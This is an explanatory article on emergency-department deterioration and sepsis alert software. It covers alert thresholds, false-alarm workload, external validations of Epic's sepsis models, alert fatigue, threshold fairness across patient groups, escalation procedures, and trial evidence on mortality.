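Suppose 200 patients a day pass through a waiting room and 4 of them deteriorate. The hospital can set its alert software to one of two thresholds, and a nurse spends ten minutes on each alert.

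| Per day | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 60% |
| Specificity | 90% | 95% |
| Deteriorating patients caught | 3 of 4 | 2.4 of 4 |
| False alarms | 19.6 | 9.8 |
| All alerts | 22.6 | 12.2 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 20% |
| Nursing time | 3 h 46 min | 2 h 2 min |

The lower threshold catches 0.6 more patients a day, or about four a week, but produces 10.4 more alerts a day. Each extra patient caught therefore requires 17 extra alerts and almost three hours of nursing time. Only about 6% of the extra alerts are correct, well below the overall figure of 13%.

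Spending three hours of review time to find one extra patient is reasonable if the department has the staff and an earlier review would change what happens to the patient, as it might for someone who needs antibiotics. The case is stronger where staff rarely repeat observations, because nobody else is likely to find that patient. It is also stronger if reviews are short. At three minutes each, staff would spend less than an hour per extra patient.

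The higher threshold makes more sense if one nurse covers the whole room and would have to give up routine checks to answer the alerts. It saves 104 minutes a day, enough for 52 more sets of observations at the two minutes per set reported by the Singapore hospital that tested smartwatches. Those checks might well find more than 0.6 deteriorating patients a day, including some whose old measurements would never have triggered an alert.

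### What a false alarm costs the queue

An alert that also changes the order in which patients are treated makes some of them wait longer. Suppose a department has one treatment space and each patient needs 20 minutes. If software moves the patient in eleventh place to the front, she starts treatment 200 minutes sooner, and each of the ten people she passed waits 20 minutes longer.

If an alert moves a patient ahead of ten others waiting for one treatment space, and each treatment takes 20 minutes, she waits 200 minutes less and the others wait 200 minutes more between them. The move does good only if she needs treatment more urgently than they do. If the alarm was false, one of the ten may be the patient who is really getting worse. Someone who is passed by three false alarms waits an extra hour. With five treatment spaces, each move would delay each of the others by about four minutes.

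A false alarm that leads only to a brief review takes ten minutes of a nurse's time and doesn't change the order of the queue. If the same nurse also does triage, new arrivals wait ten minutes longer for their first assessment. But this usually does far less harm than wrongly reordering the queue.

A department can therefore use a low threshold for checking a patient and require stronger evidence before moving the patient up the queue. Suppose a nurse reviews all 22.6 daily alerts in the example, recognises nine in ten of the deteriorating patients, and wrongly moves up one in ten of the rest. Each day, 2.7 deteriorating patients and about 2 others would move up, so 58% of the moves would be right. If the software moved up every patient with an alert, 13% of the moves would be right. The nurse would still wrongly leave a deteriorating patient in place about twice a week, which is a good reason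 to repeat the observations soon after a review that finds nothing.

### Why a good AUC does not settle the matter

Vendors often advertise the AUC (area under the curve), which measures only how well software ranks ill patients above well ones. It does not depend on the share of patients who are ill, so software with a high AUC can still send mostly false alarms when the condition is rare.

In *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis*, Brown, Jones and colleagues (2016) tested an alert on 93,773 visits to a Utah ED in 2009 and 2010, about 208 a day. The AUC was 0.953, but only 0.38% of visits involved severe sepsis, and fewer than 6 in 100 alerts were correct at the threshold the hospital used. The rows below all come from the same model.

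| Threshold (estimated probability) | Sensitivity | False alarms per day | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.330 | 54.3% | 3.3 | 11.4% |
| 0.050 (in use) | 76.4% | 9.6 | 5.8% |
| 0.036 | 80.1% | 12.0 | 4.9% |
| 0.026 | 85.2% | 15.0 | 4.2% |
| 0.017 | 89.2% | 20.3 | 3.3% |

A common statistical rule picks the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, which here is 0.017. This rule gives a percentage point of each equal weight. In this department, however, an extra point of specificity would prevent about two false alarms a day, while an extra point of sensitivity would identify one more patient every four months. Before the launch, the clinicians instead asked for a sensitivity of 80% and fewer than 15 false alarms a day. This approach is more practical because the people answering the alerts can at least judge that trade-off.

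The actual positive predictive value was probably somewhat higher than these figures. Brown and colleagues counted an alert as correct only if the patient went straight from the ED to intensive care, so an alert for a patient with sepsis who went to an ordinary ward counted as false.

AUC can be highest where alerts are least useful. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports results by triage level for a sepsis model run silently at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. At level 1, 18.2% of patients had sepsis and the AUC was 0.74. At level 4, the AUC was 0.95, but only 30 of 25,534 patients had sepsis. A measure that roughly averages positive predictive value across thresholds was 0.34 at level 1 and 0.04 at level 4. Waiting rooms hold few level 1 patients and many at levels 3 and 4.

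Children's EDs face the same problem. *Derivation and Validation of Predictive Models for Early Pediatric Sepsis* (2025) reports models with an AUC of up to 0.94 for sepsis within 48 hours. A positive result multiplied the odds of sepsis by at most about 6. If 1 child in 500 had sepsis, an alert would raise a child's chance of having it to about 1.2%, so roughly 80 children would need a review for each one with sepsis.

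### What happened with the Epic Sepsis Model

Dutta and colleagues tested a model from Epic, an American electronic health records company. The model's first version came out in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and each hospital decides which score triggers an alert.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested that version on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. With the alert threshold set at a score of 6, the software flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 (67%) of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. Of the 843 it caught, only 183 had not already received timely antibiotics. The software therefore flagged about 38 stays for every patient whose treatment an alert might have sped up.

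Epic had reported better results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considers imprecise. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so a score could rise because a doctor had already started treatment.

The Michigan patients were inpatients, but the first version did no better in EDs. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 visits to two public EDs in Houston. When only alerts in the six hours before sepsis counted as correct, sensitivity was 14.7% and positive predictive value was 7.6%. When the researchers counted sepsis at any time in the hospital stay, the figures for the same alerts were 41.5% and 31.4%. A hospital comparing products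 should check the time window first, since the window alone can change the results this much.

In Houston, half of the alerts on patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun. The alert also appeared only when a clinician opened the patient's chart, so it could do little for patients in the waiting room whose charts nobody had opened.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which a hospital can retrain on its own patients' data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits and stays at four American health systems. For each system, they found the score that gave a sensitivity of 60%.

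| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. MetroHealth's results are very close to those for the higher threshold in the waiting-room example. MetroHealth had the best AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. The score needed to reach the same sensitivity ranged from 14 to 37, so a hospital can't safely copy another's threshold without checking it on local data.

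The 60% figure also overstates the model's sensitivity. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet, and the researchers excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis in that hour without one. These excluded patients made up 30.1% of all patients with sepsis at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the sensitivity there falls from 60% to about 42%. Many people in a waiting room have also had no blood drawn.

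Hospitals that don't retrain the model may get weaker results. In their preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the standard version at three Boston-area hospitals, using the score of 25 that Epic suggests as a starting point. Sensitivity was 62%, with 6 false alerts for every true one when each stay counted once. But the software keeps recalculating the score, so a patient can pass the threshold many times. When the researchers checked the scores hour by hour to see whether sepsis followed within eight hours, they found 24 false alerts for every true one. This figure is closer to what staff would experience if the software repeated its alerts.

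Hospitals often mute repeat alerts for some hours. Wong and colleagues recommend this in their 2026 study, and it reduces interruptions. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the hour-by-hour AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, little better than chance. They suspect that early false alarms muted later alerts that would have mattered. A waiting patient's condition can change a lot in eight hours, so it might be safer to mute repeats only while the patient's score stays the same or falls.

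Dutta and colleagues' silent test is the best guide to the workload in a department that wants high sensitivity. The test used a retrained model, and 68% of the visits were ED visits that ended without admission. With the alert threshold set at a score of 9, the model caught 82.4% of patients with sepsis and flagged 21.2% of all visits. At that rate, a department with 200 visits a day would get 42 alerts a day, about 5 of them correct, and spend seven hours reviewing them. At every threshold, half or fewer of the alerts were correct.

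Their results also leave some doubt about how much the model adds to a doctor's own suspicion. The AUC barely changed when they used only scores from before a doctor had ordered antibiotics or blood cultures, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate test, another sign of suspicion. Part of that drop may be because the comparison included a different set of patients.

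### Overrides and alert fatigue

Clinicians dismiss most alerts from hospital software. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* covers one institution in the first half of 2023, where 11 of about 1,500 pop-up alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode those 11 about 95% of the time and the others 74.9% of the time. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 warnings about drug combinations for inpatients. Neither study is specific to EDs, and a drug warning that can be dismissed with a click differs from a request to go and see a patient.

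A high override rate does not prove fatigue. In the waiting-room example, 87% of alerts at the lower threshold are false, so nurses who answered every alert and judged each one perfectly would still reject that share. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* similarly notes that an override may reflect a duplicate message or a sound clinical decision. A hospital learns more from the share of correct alerts that staff dismissed, which it can find by reviewing the patients who deteriorated.

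Staff may stop reading alerts when there are too many. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how repeated false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians dismiss correct alerts too. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a health system where 53,106 pop-ups a month took up about 71 hours of staff time. This works out to less than five seconds each, which is hardly long enough to read a message and think about the patient. In *Lessons learned from sepsis microlearning intervention* (2025), researchers attached a short lesson to a sepsis alert for nurses. The alert fired more than 30,000 times, and nurses opened the lesson 30 times. Busy nurses have good reasons to skip a lesson, so this is better evidence about teaching through pop-ups than about how nurses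 treat patients.

Trust affected the choice of threshold at the Utah ED. Clinicians there tended to reject alerts based on vital signs alone, so the hospital delayed the alert from 60 to 90 minutes after arrival so that more blood results would be back. Brown and colleagues report that accuracy hardly improved but that staff trusted the alert more. The delay gave staff half an hour less warning, so it is worthwhile only if they would otherwise have ignored many correct alerts.

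Alert fatigue can cancel out the benefit of a lower threshold. In the waiting-room example, alerts flag 3 deteriorating patients a day at the lower threshold and 2.4 at the higher one. If nurses answer every alert at the higher threshold but only three-quarters of them at the lower one, the lower threshold leads to 2.25 useful reviews a day instead of 2.4. To do better than the higher threshold, the lower one needs a response rate above 80%. A hospital that lowers its threshold should measure the share of alerts that nurses review before and after the change.

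### When one threshold misses more patients in some groups

A single threshold can work well for one group of patients and badly for another. Tuttle and colleagues found that results with an alert at a score of 25 differed sharply by age.

| Age | Patients with sepsis | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 54 | 35.2% | 99.2% | 0.87 |
| 34 to 69 | 445 | 58.9% | 91.1% | 0.86 |
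| Over 69 | 550 | 67.1% | 67.8% | 0.75 |

The software missed 35 of the 54 youngest patients with sepsis. With so few cases, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 24% to 49%, but even the top of that range is well below the figure for the oldest group. The AUC is higher for the young because the model ranked them well against each other, but their scores were lower overall, so few of those with sepsis reached the threshold of 25. A lower threshold for younger adults could catch more of them without causing many false alarms, since fewer than 1 in 100 of those without sepsis triggered an alert, compared with almost 1 in 3 among patients over 69.

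An audit that compares only AUC between groups would miss this problem. In their 2026 fairness audit, Wong and colleagues compared typical scores and AUC by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major differences beyond those associated with the rate of sepsis. That is reassuring about how the model ranks patients, but a hospital also needs to know the sensitivity for each group at the threshold it uses.

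In the Boston-area study, sensitivity was 64.7% for men and 58.9% for women, and 63.1% for white patients and 59.7% for Black patients. Chance could explain either gap. But only 77 Black patients had sepsis, so the estimate for them has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, and a large difference between Black and white patients remains possible.

Faulty measurements can also put a group at a disadvantage. A pulse oximeter estimates oxygen saturation by shining light through the skin, and it can read too high in people with dark skin. Suppose a patient has 3 points on NEWS2 from her pulse and breathing. Her true saturation of 93% should add 2 points, and a total of 5 calls for an urgent response. If the oximeter reads 96%, her score stays at 3. The software cannot detect the error, but staff can look for it by comparing oximeter readings with blood samples taken at about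 the same time and grouping the results by skin tone. Recorded race is a poor substitute for skin tone, which varies widely within each racial category.

Language affects what staff enter in the record. New confusion scores 3 points on NEWS2, but a nurse who shares no language with the patient may not notice it. A vague complaint such as "unwell" also gives a model less information than "crushing chest pain". In an opinion column, *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, Basu (2026) worries that software will treat the ability to describe an illness in terms it recognises as a sign of medical need. A hospital can test for this by comparing sensitivity and missing data between patients who needed an interpreter and those who did not.

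Basu notes that in the Kaiser Permanente triage data, Black men were 41% more likely than white women to be under-triaged. The wait can add to this disparity. If a less urgent level also means less frequent observations, the software gets new data on those patients later and sends alerts later, even with the same threshold for everyone. An audit should therefore also compare how often each group is observed.

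Counting missed patients fairly is difficult when the condition is defined by how doctors treated it. In most of these sepsis studies, a patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered both cultures and antibiotics. If doctors overlook sepsis more often in one group, those patients are recorded as not having sepsis, and any alert on them counts as false. Clinicians can reduce this bias by reviewing a sample of charts from each group, including patients who had no alert. They can also count events that depend less on a doctor's suspicion, such as cardiac arrest or death within a few days.

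Checking a threshold for a small group of patients takes a long period of data. A department with four deteriorating patients a day has 1,460 a year. A group that makes up 5% of them has 73, which again gives a margin of error of about 11 points. One hospital may therefore have to combine several years of records or share data with others before it can tell whether its threshold works poorly for those patients.

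## Turning an alert into a bedside review, and whether it saves lives

Three hours into her wait, the woman with chest pain has a NEWS2 score of 6, and the software sends an alert. The alert helps her only if someone comes to her chair, repeats her measurements and starts the treatment she needs.

Hospitals often specify only the first step of the response. *Impact of manual sepsis screening in hospitalized adult patients*, a 2026 review, covers 17 studies in which staff, mostly nurses, checked patients for signs of sepsis. In all 17, staff notified a doctor or another clinician after a positive result. Only two studies also involved sending a rapid response team, a group with critical care skills that treats patients who are getting worse.

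### A procedure for the waiting room

A department can write down the rest of the response in advance. The times below are an example for a NEWS2 score of 5 or 6, and each department would have to adjust them to its own staffing.

| Time since the alert | Who | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 min | Waiting-room nurse | Gets a phone message with the patient's name, location, score and what has changed |
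| 3 min | Nurse in charge | Gets the message if the first nurse has not accepted it |
| 6 min | Senior emergency doctor | Gets a phone call if neither nurse has accepted it |
| 10 min | Whoever accepted | Reaches the patient and repeats the observations |
| 15 min | Same person | Has done an ECG and taken blood, and calls a doctor if the score is still 5 or more |
| 30 min | Doctor | Examines the patient and decides on treatment and where she should wait |

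The message goes to whoever holds the role on that shift, not to a named nurse, who may have gone home. An ignored alert reaches a doctor after six minutes, but only if different people hold the three roles. In the Fredericton case, one person was both team lead and triage nurse for most of the night, so the first two messages would have gone to the same phone.

Staff can accept an alert without seeing the patient, so if nobody has entered new observations within ten minutes, the software can also send the alert to the next person.

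The nurse also needs standing orders that let her do an ECG, take blood and give pain relief before a doctor is free. Without them, the review may only confirm that the patient is ill. Nurses in the Kaiser Permanente departments already work this way for suspected heart attacks, ordering an ECG whatever the triage level.

If no cubicle is free, a doctor can still examine the woman in a side room, and a nurse may be able to start fluids or antibiotics in a chair. Someone must also decide whether a more stable patient can give up a monitored space, and the nurse in charge is best placed to do this because she knows who is in every cubicle. If the woman has to stay in the waiting room, she needs new observations about every 15 minutes, and the senior doctor needs to know she is there.

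Hospitals mute repeat alerts for very different lengths of time. At Duke University's hospitals, a page about a deteriorating patient silences further pages about that patient for six hours, according to the university's innovation institute, DIHI. In two San Diego EDs, the mute lasts eight hours if the nurse suspects no infection and 12 hours after any other answer. On the Saudi wards described in *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021), it lasts 12 hours if the doctor rules out sepsis and 24 hours if the doctor confirms it.

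These periods are too long for a waiting room. An eight-hour mute that began at hour three would block alerts about the woman until hour 11. A one-hour mute that ends early if her score rises would suit her better. The Saudi system has one feature worth copying. If a doctor answers "remind me later" or "I am not from the primary team", the pop-up returns the next time a doctor opens the file.

### Pop-ups, phones, boards and remote hubs

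| Channel | Who sees the alert | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pop-up in the record | Whoever opens the patient's chart | Nobody may open it during the wait |
| Phone message | The person carrying the phone | It interrupts other work, and that person may be busy |
| Department board | Anyone who looks | Nobody in particular has to act |
| Remote hub | A nurse watching many patients elsewhere | The nurse can't examine the patient and must find someone who can |

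The San Diego departments use a pop-up for COMPOSER, a model that predicts sepsis within the next four hours. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) explains why nurses receive it. The pop-up appears only when someone opens the patient's chart, which nurses do often, while an emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients at once. The nurse sees the main reasons for the alert and can message a doctor from the same window. This suits patients who already have a nurse, but staff may not open the chart of a patient in the waiting room until her turn comes.

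Alerts sent to phones don't depend on anyone opening a chart. RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, sends its highest-risk alerts straight to the phones of rapid response teams instead of relying on screens in the record (Pennic, 2026, *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*). On the Saudi wards, the bedside nurse and the doctor get pop-ups, and the charge nurse gets an audible message on a mobile device.

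A department board is a weaker alarm, but it shows the nurse in charge all the high scores together, which helps when two patients need the same cubicle. Arabi and colleagues also describe a dashboard that shows managers what share of alerts staff answered and how long they took, which the managers reviewed every two weeks. An ED could use similar reports to find the hours when nobody responds.

St. Luke's, a network of 16 hospital campuses in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, monitors patients from a remote hub. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *St. Luke’s Health Network uses AI tool to reduce cardiac arrests* describes a nurse there who watches three screens showing the status of all patients. The software, the Epic Deterioration Index, scores each inpatient from 0 to 100. The hub gets an alert when a score rises above 60. If a patient is getting worse quickly, the alert may also go directly to the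 patient's own team or the rapid response team.

A hub nurse can read the chart without interruption and spare bedside staff some false alarms, but has less information when the patient is in a waiting room, where the last observations may be hours old. The hub could also receive too many alerts. At the high-sensitivity threshold in Dutta and colleagues' silent test, a department with 200 visits a day would generate about 42 sepsis alerts a day. Ten such departments would send one hub an alert about every three and a half minutes.

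### How nurses experience alerts

Anna Stone, a nurse at a St. Luke's hospital, noticed on her first round that a patient's heart rate was high. Before she could open the chart and decide whether to call for help, a critical care doctor arrived. A monitor had detected a drop in the patient's oxygen level, and software had alerted the doctor's team. Stone told The Philadelphia Inquirer that she finds it reassuring that the software monitors patients when she is out of the room.

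Wells and Park (2026) give a less positive account in *AI Comes for Nursing*, a report for the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the AI industry. They follow Susan, a fictional nurse whose shift combines the experiences of real nurses. As Susan goes to check on a patient she has chosen to see, a virtual nurse whose name and location she never learns sends her instead to one at risk of falling. No one comes to help her. Neither account shows how common such experiences are. Stone's employer was promoting its system, and Wells and Park chose what to include in Susan's day.

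Response rates cover many more staff. In San Diego, nurses closed only 5.9% of COMPOSER's pop-ups without choosing an answer. On the Saudi wards, nurses acknowledged alerts for 73% of the patients who had one, and doctors for 72%. By contrast, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged 13% of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts in 2023.

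The low number of alerts probably explains some of this. COMPOSER sent about 235 a month across both departments, or 1.65 per nurse, and it's easier to answer an alert carefully when one comes every few weeks. Still, an answer on the screen doesn't prove that anyone saw the patient. Nurses in San Diego chose "will notify MD immediately" for just over half the alerts, but the published figures don't include how often a doctor then came, or how soon.

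### Fewer deaths at 11 New Jersey hospitals

In the largest recent study of a complete response, Nahass and colleagues (*NEJM AI*, July 2026) studied 23,132 high-risk inpatients at 11 hospitals before and after RWJBarnabas Health introduced alerts from the Epic Deterioration Index. The software recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes and notifies the rapid response team when the score passes 60. According to RWJBarnabas Health (2026), deaths in hospital among these patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The share of stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

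Those percentages somewhat overstate the change. They correspond to 24% lower odds of death, but after adjustment for differences between patients, the odds were 18% lower (an odds ratio of 0.82). Applied to the original death rate, the adjusted figure gives about 33 fewer deaths per 1,000 high-risk stays instead of 45. Team calls occurred in 122 more stays per 1,000. If the calls caused the whole improvement, they saved about one life for every four additional stays with a call.

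Like the study of TriageGO, this one compared patients before and after the change, so care may have been improving anyway. Staff may also have measured patients more often after the rollout, which could have pushed milder cases above 60 and lowered the death rate even if care had not improved.

The researchers credit the whole programme, including staff training, greater awareness, alerts in the record and automatic messages to the teams. They had first spent several years testing the score at their main teaching hospital. A hospital that bought the same score without the rest should not expect the same result.

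Other studies of inpatients also report fewer deaths with alerts. In Kaiser Permanente's northern California hospitals, remote nurses contact a rapid response team on the patient's unit, which makes a structured assessment and then agrees on a plan with the patient's doctor. Kaiser Permanente reports that 15.8% of patients died within 30 days of an alert where the system was running, compared with 20.4% of similar patients where it was not. In a smaller study at Mount Sinai in New York, researchers sent alerts to care teams on some units and withheld them on others. HospiMedica's *AI-Generated Real-Time Alerts for Declining Health Speeds Up Treatment* reports fewer deaths with alerts, but the study covered 2,740 patients on only four units and had no random assignment, so differences between the units could explain much of the result.

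St. Luke's reports that cardiac arrests fell 34% between 2022 and 2024, and that survival after an arrest rose from 24% to 36%. Together these would mean about 44% fewer deaths after cardiac arrest. But the network reported these figures itself, without a comparison group, and recorded arrests can also fall if more dying patients choose not to be resuscitated.

Researchers also disagree about whether a rapid response call is a good sign. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) covers 9,938 inpatients at one academic hospital that also used Epic's score. It compares patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it, who should otherwise be similar. The combined risk of a rapid response call, transfer to intensive care or cardiac arrest was 10.4 percentage points lower among patients exposed to the alerts.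 This study counted fewer calls as a success, although more calls were part of the treatment in New Jersey. Staff at the academic hospital may have acted before a call became necessary. A department therefore can't tell from the number of calls alone whether its patients are better off.

### Sepsis alerts in two emergency departments

COMPOSER is more relevant to a waiting room because Boussina and colleagues studied it in EDs. They compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before its launch in December 2022 with 1,152 from the 145 days after. After the launch, 9.5% of the patients died in hospital. The researchers estimate that 11.4% would have died without the alerts, a difference of 1.9 percentage points, or 22 deaths.

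The death rate before the launch was 10.3%, so the observed fall was only 0.8 points. The rest of the 1.9-point fall depends on a statistical model, which predicted that deaths would have risen without the alerts. That is reasonable because the alerts ran mostly in winter, when sepsis tends to kill more people. But the model was based on only the previous two years, and the pandemic affected both.

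A second problem is that the number of sepsis deaths per day did not fall, even though the share of sepsis patients who died did. The departments recorded 7.2 patients with sepsis per day before the launch and 7.9 after it. Multiplying these figures by the death rates gives about 0.74 sepsis deaths per day before the launch and 0.75 after it.

This has two possible explanations. Winter and rising demand may have brought in more patients who were just as ill, and more of them survived. Or the alerts may have led staff to diagnose sepsis in people with milder infections who would have lived anyway, which would lower the death rate without saving anyone. Arabi and colleagues warn that earlier detection often causes this problem in studies of sepsis alerts. In San Diego, patients had the same median score for organ damage in both periods, which favours the first explanation, but a median can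 stay the same even when mild cases increase.

Treatment improved a little. The share of patients who received every recommended element of early sepsis care rose from an expected 48.4% to 53.4%, and the share who received timely antibiotics rose from an expected 82.8% to 84.6%. Even if every extra patient given timely antibiotics would otherwise have died, this would explain only 1.8 points of the 1.9-point fall in mortality. Some other patients may have received antibiotics sooner within the permitted time, which these percentages don't measure, and more patients received enough fluid.

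The nurses' answers offer some support. In the researchers' model, a typical 80-year-old man waits 7.7 hours from triage to antibiotics when the nurse said she would notify a doctor, and 14.5 hours when she suspected no infection. The nurse's judgement probably explains much of that gap, since patients who don't seem to have an infection get antibiotics later.

Deaths fell significantly at the department in a hospital that serves many poor and uninsured patients, but not at the other, in a specialist academic hospital. The first department may have had more missed sepsis for an alert to catch, or the difference may be due to chance. The researchers did not measure harm to patients who received antibiotics after an alert but turned out not to have sepsis.

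### Why quick responses can look better than they are

More data, from five hospitals, are available for TREWS, a sepsis alert from Johns Hopkins University. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, it screened 469,419 hospital encounters over two years and sent 31,591 alerts. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of them, 53% within an hour and 73% within three. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the cases they evaluated. At clinicians' request, the version in use waited for a sign of organ damage before sending an alert. This was meant to avoid false alarms, but it meant somewhat less warning time.

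*Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports the best-known result, that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. Both groups had alerts, so this compares quick responses with slow ones and does not show the effect of having the software.

Patients whose alerts get a quick response may die less often because the hospital is less busy, not because of the response. Suppose the alerts have no effect, and that 10% of patients with sepsis die on quiet shifts and 15% on busy ones. Clinicians confirm 90 of 100 alerts within three hours on quiet shifts, and 40 of 100 on busy ones. Of the 130 patients with a quick response, 15 die, or 11.5%. Of the other 70, 10 die, or 14.3%. Quick responses appear to save almost three lives per 100 patients, although the difference comes entirely from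 how busy the hospital was.

The illness itself can have the same effect. A patient with vague symptoms and several other diseases may be harder to treat, and also gets diagnosed later than one with a high fever and an obvious chest infection. Patients who die before anyone opens the alert also count in the slow group. Some bias may work in the opposite direction, because staff hurry to the patients who look sickest. Researchers can adjust for severity and illnesses in the record, but the record seldom shows how busy the doctor was. The 3.3 points could be partly real, but a hospital shouldn't use them to estimate how many lives an alert would save.

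### What randomised trials have found

SCREEN, the trial on the Saudi wards, avoids much of this difficulty because the researchers randomized when each ward got its alerts. They divided 45 wards at five hospitals into nine groups. At first the software ran silently on every ward, and every two months another randomly chosen group began to see its alerts. A patient triggered an alert by showing two of three signs within 12 hours: low blood pressure, fast breathing or reduced consciousness. The nurse then had to tell the doctor, who had to assess the patient and record whether they had sepsis.

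The results, published in *JAMA* in December 2024, are harder to interpret than Solomon (2024) suggests in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality*. According to Critical Care Reviews, 937 of 29,442 patients (3.2%) died in hospital within 90 days with visible alerts, compared with 961 of 30,613 (3.1%) with silent alerts. A 15% lower risk of death with visible alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%) appeared only after adjustment for time, ward and patient differences.

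There was good reason to adjust the results, because the wards moved to visible alerts during the pandemic and patients with alerts were therefore more likely to have COVID-19 on admission (11.8%, against 5.2%) or a weakened immune system. Equal death rates in a sicker group could well mean that the alerts helped, but the apparent benefit depends entirely on the adjustment being right.

The 15% reduction, about 165 fewer deaths than expected, can be checked against the number of extra treatments. Among patients who triggered an alert, about 330 more received intravenous fluids within 12 hours than expected from the silent-alert rate, and about 370 more received new antibiotics during their stay. Even if no patient received both, the extra treatment would have had to save nearly a quarter of them. That is a lot to expect, unless alerts also led to earlier treatment for other patients.

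Some outcomes were worse with alerts. More patients needed an emergency resuscitation call (1.0% against 0.6%), more started dialysis (4.5% against 3.6%), and slightly more developed *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that often follows antibiotics. All three differences remained after adjustment. Greater staff alertness might explain the extra resuscitation calls, but it would not explain the extra dialysis. A department that introduces sepsis alerts should therefore count the antibiotics given to patients without sepsis as well as the sepsis cases it catches.

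The Taiwanese ECG trial has a cleaner design. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, randomised 15,965 patients under the care of 39 doctors. Software read each patient's ECG and estimated the risk of death. In the alert group, the doctor received the report, plus a warning message if the risk was above a threshold that about one in ten ED or ward patients exceeds. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the alert group died, compared with 4.3% of the control group.

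Lin and colleagues found about seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients with the alerts, or roughly one fewer for every 14 alerts. This is a large benefit from a message that only warns that the patient is at high risk. High-risk patients in the alert group received more intensive care, and the benefit was mainly among them, as one would expect if the alerts worked. Their rate of cardiac death was 0.2% with alerts and 2.4% without, a difference of about 18 deaths. But the alert group had roughly 56 fewer deaths overall, so most of the difference must come from something other than fewer cardiac deaths in high-risk patients. The researchers say they don't fully know how the alert reduced deaths.

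The confidence interval runs from a 30% reduction to a 1% reduction, so the true effect could be very small. Thirteen of the researchers may profit from use of the software outside Taiwan's military hospitals. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review from August 2026, found no other randomised trial whose main result was a reduction in mortality.

A similar trial, *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (2025), found no reduction in deaths when software read inpatients' ECGs for signs that the heart was pumping weakly. Mortality was 4.3% with the software's help and 4.5% without it, a hazard ratio of 1.00. Doctors ordered an ultrasound scan of the heart, the obvious next test, about equally often in both groups (17.1% with alerts and 17.3% without). If the alerts didn't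 change what doctors did, they were unlikely to reduce deaths. However, the confidence interval includes a 16% reduction in deaths, so the trial doesn't contradict Lin and colleagues.

Three other randomised trials tested different alerts. NEJM Journal Watch summarises one that took place on hospital units and used software that worked from nurses' notes. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review of sepsis alerts in emergency care, describes a Thai trial in an ED. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* describes the third, which tested software that looked for heart attacks on the ECGs of 43,234 patients. The researchers measured the time from ED patients' arrival until doctors reopened the blocked artery.

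| Alert | Setting | Outcome | With alerts | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score from nurses' notes | 74 hospital units | Died in hospital | 0.55% | 0.95% |
| Sepsis | Thai ED | Antibiotics within an hour | 68% | about 60% |
| Heart attack | EDs | Median time to reopened artery | 82 min | 96 min |

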